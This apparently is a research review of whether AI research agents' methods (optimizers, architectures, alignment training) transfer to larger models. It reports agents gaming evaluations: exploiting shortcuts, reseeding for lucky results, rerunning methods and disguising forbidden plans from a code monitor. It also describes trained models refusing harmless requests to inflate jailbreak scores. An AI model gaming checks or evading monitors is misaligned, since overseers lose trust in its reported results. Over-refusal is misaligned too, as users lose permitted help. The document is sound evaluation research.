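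Similarly, in research on generalization, one definition of transportability forbids retraining in the new population, while some definitions of transfer learning allow it (*Switching Contexts*, 2021).

A method can transfer to larger models even when its original configuration doesn't, so testing only a fixed configuration can make the method look worse than it is. Qiu and colleagues tuned Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on a model with 190 million parameters, then moved to larger ones. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) unchanged, the speedups over AdamW quickly disappeared. When they adjusted both settings by rules based on the model's dimensions, all three optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

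Zhao and colleagues tested architectural changes without retuning the training recipe, because tuning it separately for each change could give some changes an unfair advantage. One change, HybridNorm, clearly helped at 1.2 billion parameters but made training fail at 3 billion with all three seeds. The researchers acknowledge that a retuned recipe might have worked, so the result is stronger evidence against HybridNorm with that recipe than against HybridNorm in general.

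The opposite mistake is to credit the original method with the success of a repaired one. SOAP worked at large scale after Khona and colleagues found out why the reference version failed and changed it, so the idea transferred, but only with further research. If an agent had invented SOAP and people had made the repair, crediting the agent with the final result would overstate what its own method could do.

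A method can be hard to separate from its settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Hyperball, an addition to existing optimizers that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. This makes the settings easier to reuse. Across models of different widths and depths, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4, compared with two to four for the usual approach. But *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduces Hyperball's behaviour just by changing Muon's learning-rate schedule. Some of what looks like a new method may therefore be better tuning, although a reliable way to tune can be useful too.

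### The record of human-made methods

Researchers have claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW for many published optimizers. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They then used the pattern in the best settings to predict good settings for the largest models.

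No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were about 1.1 times as fast, which gives a transfer ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. That small speedup didn't improve performance on other tests. In the longest runs, the models averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW.

Weak baselines explain much of the gap between the published claims and these results. Changing only the peak learning rate in a well-known AdamW recipe from GPT-3 made training almost twice as fast, which is about the largest speedup claimed for new optimizers. Even carefully tuned settings can fail to carry over to a different training setup. The team behind the Sophia optimizer had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW unusually low. With proper shuffling,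 Wen, Hall and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia in models below half a billion parameters.

Researchers still disagree about whether the speedup shrinks with scale. Qiu and colleagues report that *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which compared 11 methods, also found a decline. They suspect that studies disagree mainly because of poorly chosen settings for large models. Wen, Hall and colleagues adjusted their settings for model size, but at 1.2 billion parameters they checked the predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW. Muon's settings could have been slightly off, and a small error in loss would be enough to hide a sizeable speedup. Qiu and colleagues' own estimate is somewhat generous because it leaves out the compute used for the optimizers' updates.

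Newer results are more favourable to Muon. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) finds that AdamW needs 1.55 times as much computing power as Muon to reach the same loss, and that Muon's advantage shows little sign of shrinking over the range tested. Wen, Hall and colleagues had extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But when Khona and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active at a time, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW. The Muon-trained model scored higher on coding (63.5% against 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%). They used very large batches, which suit Muon, and set its learning rate by matching the size of AdamW's updates instead of searching for the best value. The experiment is good evidence that Muon works at this scale, but it doesn't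 precisely measure Muon's gain over an equally tuned baseline.

Hyperball also seems to restore some of the lost speedup. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. Yet in the nanoGPT speedrun, Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, so an agent that kept only changes that lowered the step count would have discarded Hyperball. Testing transfer only for methods that win a small-scale contest can therefore miss methods that would help more at larger scale.

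Architecture changes have a worse record than the best optimizers. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found that many published changes didn't help in a shared test, and Zhao and colleagues count about five meaningful improvements out of more than 40. Their own study compared 19 newer changes with an unmodified model of 1.2 billion parameters. Six scored higher than seed noise would usually explain, six scored lower, and seven were too close to the unmodified model to tell. Only two of the improvements passed a stricter test, which allowed for the chance that a few of so many comparisons would pass by luck, and one of those two, HybridNorm, then failed at 3 billion parameters.

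The results at 3 billion parameters were otherwise encouraging. Seven changes that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion, some only slightly, all did so again, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. But their order changed so much that the ranking at 1.2 billion was little use for predicting which would help most at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven changes look better than they were. Even the smallest gain, though, was more than four times the typical seed noise at 1.2 billion, so luck is unlikely to explain all the gains.

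This record is the right kind of comparison for agents' methods, but it leaves out the failures that researchers never published, while an agent's log contains every attempt. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes and submits the 20 that pass a fresh test in the setting where it found them. If two of the 20 clearly help on a larger model, the agent's success rate is 10%, close to the two out of 19 that passed Zhao and colleagues' stricter test. The rate across all 700 attempts would be 0.3%, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for people.

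## Did agents' methods for alignment training transfer?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In 2026, two Anthropic studies tested whether agents' methods for this work outside the setting where they were developed. In the April study, a method that had done well on a small model made no measurable difference to a production model. In the August study, the agents' methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, but that study compared the methods with untrained models, which are easier to beat than a tuned baseline.

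### Learning from a weaker teacher

In the April study, Wen and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. They scored the methods by the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The agents searched for methods using chat data, where the student predicted which of two answers people preferred.

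Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, at about $22 per agent-hour, while two people scored 0.23. The people were tuning earlier methods rather than trying to invent a new one, so the gap may reflect the difference between new and old methods as much as the difference between agents and people. The agents could also score their attempts without limit, which inflates their best result through selection bias.

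One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with a lower learning rate, and reached 0.68. A more elaborate method reached 0.93. It made small random changes to the student and favoured those that made its answers confident and independent of the order of the two options.

Wen and colleagues found most of the ideas intuitive but called a few "alien". One "alien" method keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the strong model groups similar texts. They don't report a systematic search for earlier versions of the agents' methods, so it is unclear how many were new to the field.

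### Correcting the teacher's labels

One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right and trains the student on the corrected labels. Statisticians call a probability that takes new evidence into account a posterior, so this is a posterior-label method. It works as follows:

1. The untrained strong model compares answers A and B several times, with different wordings and in both orders. The method records how strongly the model favours A each time.
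2. For each pair of answers, the method notes how confident the teacher was, which answer the strong model favoured on average, how much its preference varied, and whether it agreed with the teacher.
3. From these clues, the method estimates how often the teacher makes mistakes on different kinds of example. It has no correct labels to compare with, so it picks the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
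4. It combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own opinion to get a probability that A is better.
5. The student trains on these probabilities. Its predictions then help to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and the labels, and the method repeats this cycle once more.

When the teacher has chosen A, the fourth step uses Bayes' rule:

odds that A is better = strong model's odds for A × (chance that the teacher picks A when A is better / chance that it picks A when B is better)

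Suppose the strong model gives A a 30% chance of being better, or odds of 3 to 7. On examples like this one, the teacher picks A 80% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. The teacher's vote for A therefore doubles the odds to 6 to 7, a probability of 46%, so the corrected label still slightly favors B. With a more reliable teacher, whose rates were 95% and 5%, the same vote would raise the probability to 89%.

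The method therefore needs a strong model whose predictions are informative before training. If the model gives A close to a 50% chance every time, its predictions add little to the teacher's answers.

### How the agents' ideas narrowed

Wen and colleagues measured how much the agents' ideas narrowed without different starting directions by sorting the ideas into eleven families, such as filtering the data or training a model on its own predictions, and calculating the entropy of the distribution. Entropy is 0 bits when every agent works in the same family, 1 bit when the agents split evenly between two families, and about 3.2 bits when nine agents work in nine different families.

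Without assigned directions, entropy soon fell. With them, the agents stayed spread out and scored higher.

The agents' ideas became more complex early in the search, then stayed about as complex while the score continued to improve. Steadily growing complexity can be a sign of fitting a method to one data set. The agents usually tested which components mattered and removed those that didn't.

### Moving the methods to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

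Wen and colleagues first tested two of the ideas on new tasks that involved judging whether mathematics solutions and code were correct. They let themselves retune the settings but not add or remove components, so they were testing the methods rather than fixed configurations.

The highest-scoring idea worked on both mathematics and code. The other idea, which relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Most baselines on these tasks scored around 0.2. If the best baseline on each task also scored around 0.2, the transfer ratio would be about 1 for mathematics and 0.36 for code.

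The researchers then tried the posterior-label method, which had scored 0.78 in its original setting, on Claude Sonnet 4. They used Anthropic's production training system and a data set of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder incorrectly reports that this was the winning method. Wen and colleagues don't report testing the 0.97 method at this scale.

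They traced the failure to the first step, in which Sonnet 4 chose between two answers. Its preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. They had asked for an immediate choice of A or B, and they suspect that letting the model reason first would have produced a stronger signal. The method didn't transfer without further work, but one attempt isn't enough to conclude that the idea is useless at scale.

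The failures on code and on Sonnet 4 seem to have had much the same cause, because both methods depended on the strong model having useful preferences before training. Wen and colleagues conclude that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models on which the agents found them. A transfer test can check for such features in advance. For example, before using production compute on the posterior-label method, researchers could measure how often the new model's preferences are right before training.

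### Shortcuts that passed a test on different data

Wen and colleagues tried to catch methods that fit only their own data by including out-of-distribution tests, whose questions differ from those used in training. The chat questions came from other datasets, and the mathematics and code questions were mostly harder problems.

When agents worked directly on mathematics and code, they found shortcuts that passed these tests. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher. In code, an agent grouped the solutions by the language model that wrote them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

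The shortcuts probably survived because the researchers changed the difficulty of the problems but not how they built the data. If the same language models write the solutions to easy and hard problems, recognising which model wrote a solution helps with both. A test can therefore be out of distribution in one respect and still contain the pattern that a bad method exploits.

The agents found other ways to raise their scores. Some ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, picked the luckiest result, used that model to train the next generation, and repeated this. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

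No one on the team had predicted these tricks. The team kept mathematics and code out of the main search for this reason. It recommended that future agents optimise on several data sets at once and that researchers test the resulting methods on entirely new data sets.

### Ten alignment failures at once

The August study largely follows that advice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, with a separate search for each. The agents were trying to improve models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

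Four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and code. In each round, an agent chose an idea and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also a Claude model, read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data, or training answers written by the agent or a larger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and a separate program scored the result on test questions the agents never saw.

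For each failure, the agents had to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, or distinct parts of benchmarks, together. A method's score on each was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. If the untrained model scored 40% and the trained one 70%, the method closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third would score zero.

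The table shows the best result that Chen and colleagues report for each failure, and the size of the larger model on which they later tested the method:

| Failure | What the model does | Share of gap closed | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 4.5 times |
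| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
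| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of the truth | 26% | 2 times |

These scores come from the benchmarks that guided the search, and most are the best of 150 or more attempts, so they are somewhat inflated.

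### Results on hidden tests and larger models

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The one for sycophancy tested whether the model would keep correcting a false assumption when the user pushed back over several turns, and the one for prompt injection tested a model that was using tools. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

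The researchers also ran selected methods on larger models, some from the same family (e.g. from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B) and some from a different one (e.g. from Llama 3B to Phi 14B). The methods again improved performance on the hidden benchmarks.

The third test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, with higher scores for worse behaviour. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than untrained models for almost every type of failure and conversation length, at both model sizes.

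A higher place on the leaderboard didn't always mean a better audit, however. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points on the leaderboard for each of two failures:

| Audit score (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
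| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Audit results improved almost entirely between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the winning method did no better than a mid-ranked one, so the later part of the search seems to have raised the benchmark score without improving the model's behavior in new conversations. With only four methods for each failure, Chen and colleagues can't rule out that progress continued too slowly to detect. The method near the bottom for deception left the model worse than it was without training, despite a positive benchmark score.

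### The comparison with 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a training method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

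That average is for a team of five agents, or about 32 agent-hours. At roughly $4 per agent-hour, the model fees come to about $130, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time at the study's rate of $150 an hour. The $130 excludes the cost of the chips the agents needed for their experiments.

The researchers couldn't run experiments or revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues implemented each finished idea and ran the training with three seeds. An agent whose method failed on one of four benchmarks could see which one and fix the problem, while a researcher whose idea had the same fault got a zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took longer to beat the human ideas, 8.6 hours on average.

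The size of the agents' lead also depends on which results are averaged. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over the best results of several searches, compared with 20% for people, averaged over all their ideas. It also reports that the agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison. They suggest that people could choose the benchmarks and refine the promising methods that agents find. A fairer test would let the human researchers run experiments too, or compare their proposals with the agents' first attempts.

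### Why one benchmark was not enough

The strongest evidence about what made the agents' methods transfer comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave a team just one benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents hadn't used, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second.

They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each optimising a different benchmark. In a typical run, the best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. On tests that a team hadn't used, its winning method made almost no difference on average.

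Models could also score well on one jailbreak benchmark by refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which made them less useful. Methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap on average, compared with 29% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

Agents that have to improve several benchmarks together can't rely on a trick that works on only one. But the extra benchmarks help only if they differ enough, as the April shortcuts showed. If all of them rewarded refusal, the agents could still raise every score by teaching the model to refuse.

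### Mostly published techniques

Chen and colleagues' agents mostly refined techniques from the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The best one used activation steering, which changes a model's internal state as it answers, to make the model less sycophantic, then trained it to give similar answers without the steering. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

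The researchers tested which part of the sycophancy method mattered by restricting what the agents could use. With ordinary training on example answers, the agents closed at most 6.0% of the gap, whatever data they chose. Adding a form of self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, and removing the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the exact differences are uncertain, but most of the gain seems to come from a kind of training researchers already knew about.

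People's ideas were sometimes similar to the agents' methods. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agent added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. The model had to correct the first and accept the second, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. The human idea concentrated training on prompts where the model had given in to pressure.

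Thirty searches that each started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In the April study, by contrast, different starting directions helped. One possible reason for the difference is that the August agents had read the same survey and could abandon their starting idea if something else worked better, so they all soon moved to the most successful published technique.

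### What happened when agents had to be novel

Chen and colleagues also ran searches on sycophancy and power seeking in which agents could train a method only if an AI judge found it sufficiently surprising. The judge searched earlier work and rated how likely a researcher would be to think of the method. With this filter, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Without it, the agents' winning methods had been about as novel as the human ideas, which scored 36 and 41.

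On the benchmarks, the novel methods did better than the usual ones for sycophancy and about as well for power seeking. In the audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one. The novel method for sycophancy was worse than the usual one and barely better than no training, despite its higher benchmark score.

The difference could be due to chance, since there were only two failures and few searches. But the experiment shows that agents can find workable methods outside the usual families when they have to, and that neither a high novelty score nor a high benchmark score guarantees that a method will generalise.

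### Searching directly on larger models

Some of the August experiments used much larger models, but they didn't test transfer, because the agents searched for methods directly on those models. Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. They tried to improve ten safety measures at once, using Petri scores to measure progress. Both models improved on all ten.

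Excessive refusal was again the main obstacle. The best version of the 32-billion-parameter model that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions the researchers rejected, 69 had this problem. Reducing one kind of bad behaviour rarely made another much worse, but large reductions in all of them tended to make the model less helpful.

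In the last experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. The agent could create training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 data sets, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

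The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure wasn't aimed only at these ten failures. The agent also optimised for the Petri score, so Petri couldn't serve as an independent check as it had for the small models. The result suggests that a weaker model can help train a stronger one on problems that researchers can already measure. It doesn't show that the new version was as well aligned as the released one in other ways, or that the improvement would last through further training.

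### How well the August tests hold up

After the search, Chen and colleagues compared the leading methods for each failure by their scores on the hidden benchmarks and chose the best one for the audits and the larger models. They tested the larger models on the same benchmarks, so those results aren't fully independent of the selection.

The bias is probably small. The benchmarks averaged around 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If three equally good methods had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would appear about three points better than it was. The Petri audits on the small models are stronger evidence, because the researchers didn't use Petri to choose the methods. This bias also doesn't affect the finding that the top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model.

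However, the hidden tests cover a limited kind of change. Chen and colleagues chose benchmarks where the bad behaviour had the same underlying cause as in the ones the agents had used. A model that lies under pressure may have a different problem from one that lies because someone instructed it to, so they didn't test a fix for the first on the second. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden test was another part of a benchmark that the agents had already optimised for.

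The check on general abilities was too weak to rule out substantial harm. It used three tests: general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on at least one test lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 points on a test and still pass.

Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be noise, but ten drops out of ten are hard to explain as noise. If the methods had no effect and the tests were independent, that would happen about one time in a thousand. The reward-hacking method, which had the highest score of all, also lowered the school mathematics score by 10 points. With four times as many questions, the check could have detected drops about half as large.

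Anthropic nevertheless describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is more cautious. In that version, the researchers write that the methods "largely" preserve general abilities, and they replaced "reliably" in the title with "well-characterized".

### Why the August methods may have transferred better

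Using several benchmarks together is the best-supported explanation, because Chen and colleagues tested what happened without it. In April, the agents optimised a single score on one kind of data. The August agents needed a method that worked on several tests of the same behaviour, so the search itself required a limited form of transfer.

Stricter scoring may also have helped. In April, agents submitted predictions, so they could look for the right answers without improving a model. In August, they had to submit a trained model, and the monitor checked their code beforehand. A later review found cheating in about 2% of the 1,601 methods, and none of these became a reported result. In most cases, agents reran the same method hoping for a better score. In others, they imitated a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Wen and colleagues gave no overall rate for April, so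 it isn't clear how much cheating fell. The review also relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning, which future models may not do.

The methods also differed. Published techniques such as preference optimization have already worked for many people on many models, so an agent that refines one starts with a method that is likely to transfer. Most of the August methods also used answers generated by the model being trained, so when the researchers moved to a larger model, it could produce new training data suited to itself. The posterior-label method also relied on the new model's outputs, but it needed a signal that Sonnet 4's outputs didn't contain.

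The August tests were also easier to pass. The transfer tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters, whereas the April method had to work in a production system. The August researchers also compared each method with a model that had received no training for the targeted failure. They had chosen small models with plenty of room to improve, and many sensible methods might therefore have helped.

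Chen and colleagues showed that the agents' training still worked on larger models, but not how much of the benefit came from anything the agents had added. To show that an agent's method kept its advantage, they would also have needed to run an ordinary published method on the larger models, with equal tuning.

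## Did machine-found architectures and training recipes transfer?

Long before agents searched for alignment methods, programs searched for better network designs and training rules. People still use some of their discoveries, but others stopped helping on new data or larger models. Research agents' discoveries have also transferred unevenly. Changes that one agent found on a 12-layer language model cut the training time of a 24-layer model by 11%, but several training choices that improved another agent's results on one image dataset made them worse on the next.

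### Before language-model agents

In neural architecture search, a program proposes a network design, trains it briefly and uses the score to decide what to try next. In 2017, Google researchers used this method to find a small building block on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They then stacked copies of the block into a larger network for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. This network, NASNet, was more accurate than the best published human designs of the time, so a design found on a small problem could transfer to a much harder one.

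It was less clear that the search method was responsible for the results. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed that random search did at least as well as a leading search method on two standard benchmarks. People had already limited the options to parts that tended to work, so even a random choice was often good. Newer designs have since overtaken NASNet, but a smaller discovery is still in use. In 2021, Google's Primer project used an evolutionary search and found that transformers learn faster if they square the output of ReLU, a simple function inside each layer. Karpathy's code for training small language models does this.

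The Lion optimizer came from a similar search in 2023, also at Google, in which a program repeatedly rewrote short optimizers and tested them on small training tasks. Optimizers that did best on these tasks could do worse on bigger ones, so the researchers tested the leading candidates on progressively larger tasks before choosing one. Lion's gains carried over to large models, more clearly for images than for language. It has since lost ground to human-made optimizers. In the comparison by Wen, Hall and colleagues, the fastest optimizers, such as Muon, treated updates as matrices, which Lion doesn't do.

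DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, is a learned rule for reinforcement learning. A neural network determines how game-playing agents update themselves, and the researchers trained it on 57 Atari games. The rule also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in its discovery. Using a wider range of games during discovery produced a rule that worked better on unfamiliar ones. These results come from the developers' own tests, and DiscoRL is too recent to have a record like Lion's. But in both projects, the researchers selected for performance beyond a single small task, much as Chen and colleagues did when they required alignment agents to improve several benchmarks together.

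### Molecules, proteins and English text

Most networks for molecules use transformer designs that people developed for language. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) tested whether molecules need a different design. An agent running GPT-5.4 used a version of Karpathy's Autoresearch to modify a transformer with about 8.6 million parameters, training each variant for five minutes. It worked separately on English text, proteins and SMILES strings, which describe a molecule as a line of characters.

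Each run had about 100 experiments. To separate architecture from tuning, Wijaya also ran an agent that could change only training settings, such as the learning rate, and a program that picked architectures at random and left the settings alone. The table shows how much each improved on a single training run of the original model. The figures are averages of each run's best result, in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of prediction error:

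| | Agent, architecture and settings | Agent, settings only | Random architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 29.9 | 5.8 | 22.7 |
| Molecules (SMILES) | 10.2 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Proteins | 9.8 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

On text, tuning alone achieved 19% of the full agent's gain, so Wijaya attributes the other 81% to architecture. Random architectures without tuning achieved about three quarters of the gain, which suggests that much of the benefit came from being able to change the architecture at all, as in the older searches.

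On molecules, tuning alone beat the full agent, but the evidence is mixed for Wijaya's claim that architecture search was counterproductive there. The tuning-only agent reached good scores significantly sooner, but the difference in final scores was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.246), and one of the five full-agent runs finished level with the tuning runs. Architecture changes may therefore have wasted experiments without making the model worse.

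The protein results are too noisy to interpret. The full agent reduced the original model's error by only about 0.25%. In one tuning run, the agent started from the original model, but its best result was worse than that model by more than the full agent's gain.

### Different designs that worked almost equally well

Wijaya then compared the best architecture from each of the 13 full-agent runs. Architectures for different kinds of data differed 1.43 times as much as architectures for the same kind, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004). Architectures for molecules tended to be shallower and wider. Those for text saved memory by sharing one set of keys and values, the model's stored information about earlier text, across all attention heads.

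Despite these differences, which suggest that each kind of data needs its own design, all 41 of the agent's changes passed the transfer test, with a loss of less than 1% on other data. Wijaya had predicted that only 35% would. Whole architectures also transferred well. The molecule architecture did slightly better on proteins than the protein architecture did, and the protein architecture beat the molecule architecture on molecules by 0.71%. The worst result was the protein architecture on text, where its error was 0.80% higher than the text architecture's.

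These findings are compatible if many architectures work almost equally well. Wijaya suggests that early results on each kind of data led the agent to a different design of similar quality. The data must have influenced the agent's choices consistently, because runs on the same data differed less than runs on different data. But that influence needn't have had much effect on the final score.

Architecture search may also be worthwhile only on text, even if its results do no harm elsewhere. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what else the agent could have done with 100 experiments. For molecules, the original architecture may already have been good enough that tuning was a better use of those experiments.

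However, a 1% limit is too loose to show that the changes kept their advantage. It is four times the agent's gain on proteins, so a change could cancel that gain and still pass. On text, a 0.80% higher error is about 0.009 bits per byte, nearly a third of the agent's gain. A change that had no effect would also count as transferring. The test shows that the changes were nearly harmless on other data, but it gives no transfer ratio.

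Some of the changes were still good candidates for transfer. Wijaya lists four that helped across all three kinds of data. They include shared keys and values, and gated layers, in which one part of a layer controls how much of another part's output passes through. Both were already well established in language models. In these small models, the agent replaced the squared ReLU, one of the more lasting results of earlier automated search, with the gated layers.

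Trained weights carried over less well than designs. When Wijaya took layers trained on text and reused them on molecules without further training, the error rose by up to 16%. Longer training also changed the ranking of designs. Wijaya trained 20 random architectures on molecules for five minutes and again for two hours, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order. A five-minute search can therefore identify large improvements, but it often ranks similarly performing designs in the wrong order.

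### Training choices that changed sign

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent used hill-climbing, one change at a time, to try to improve an unusual image classifier whose attention compares channels (the features the network computes) instead of positions in the image.

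It began with CIFAR-10 and raised accuracy from 69.67% to 96.59% with a model of about 5.8 million parameters. Nearly four fifths of the gain came from its first change, which added a standard feedforward layer to each attention block. The researchers then moved it to a 22-million-parameter model and CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but spreads them over 100 classes. Three earlier decisions turned out to be wrong there:

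| | What it does | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | Turning it off gained 0.68 points | Turning it on gained 0.77 points |
| Label smoothing | Makes the target labels less certain | Turning it off gained 0.13 points | Turning it on gained 0.30 points |
| Drop-path | Skips random parts of the network during training | Removing it gained 0.46 points | Removing it cost 0.60 points |

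All three make it harder for a model to memorise its training examples, which can slow learning in a small model with plenty of examples per class. The CIFAR-100 model was almost four times as large and had a tenth as many examples per class, so it was probably more prone to memorising and benefited from all three. Safdar and Saadeldin offer similar explanations, but they changed the data, the model size and parts of the testing procedure together, so the experiment can't show which change reversed the results.

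The changes on the two datasets also weren't exact opposites. On CIFAR-10, the agent turned off mixup together with a related technique, and on CIFAR-100 it turned on only a mild version. After the CIFAR-10 model had improved, the agent restored a little drop-path, for gains of 0.04 and 0.03 points. The best setting may therefore have depended on the model's state as well as the data.

Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance, because the researchers didn't repeat runs with new seeds. CIFAR's standard test set has 10,000 images, so the 0.13-point gain from turning off label smoothing is 13 images. The agent kept several other changes for a gain of 0.01 points, or one image. The mixup and drop-path effects are larger and less likely to be noise, although only repeated runs could confirm that.

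Carrying over the settings from CIFAR-10 hurt accuracy on CIFAR-100. The agent raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 2.03 points, and 1.07 of those points came from restoring mixup and label smoothing, which reversed decisions it had made on CIFAR-10.

The researchers report that the agent rechecked its decisions only because they told it to retune the training recipe for the new scale when the data set changed. Elsewhere, they list re-exploring the recipe as one of the model's own good habits, which is hard to reconcile with their record of interventions. There was only one run, so it is unknown whether the agent would eventually have noticed the problem without the instruction. The researchers suggest recording the conditions under which each decision was tested and automatically rechecking the most important decisions when those conditions change.

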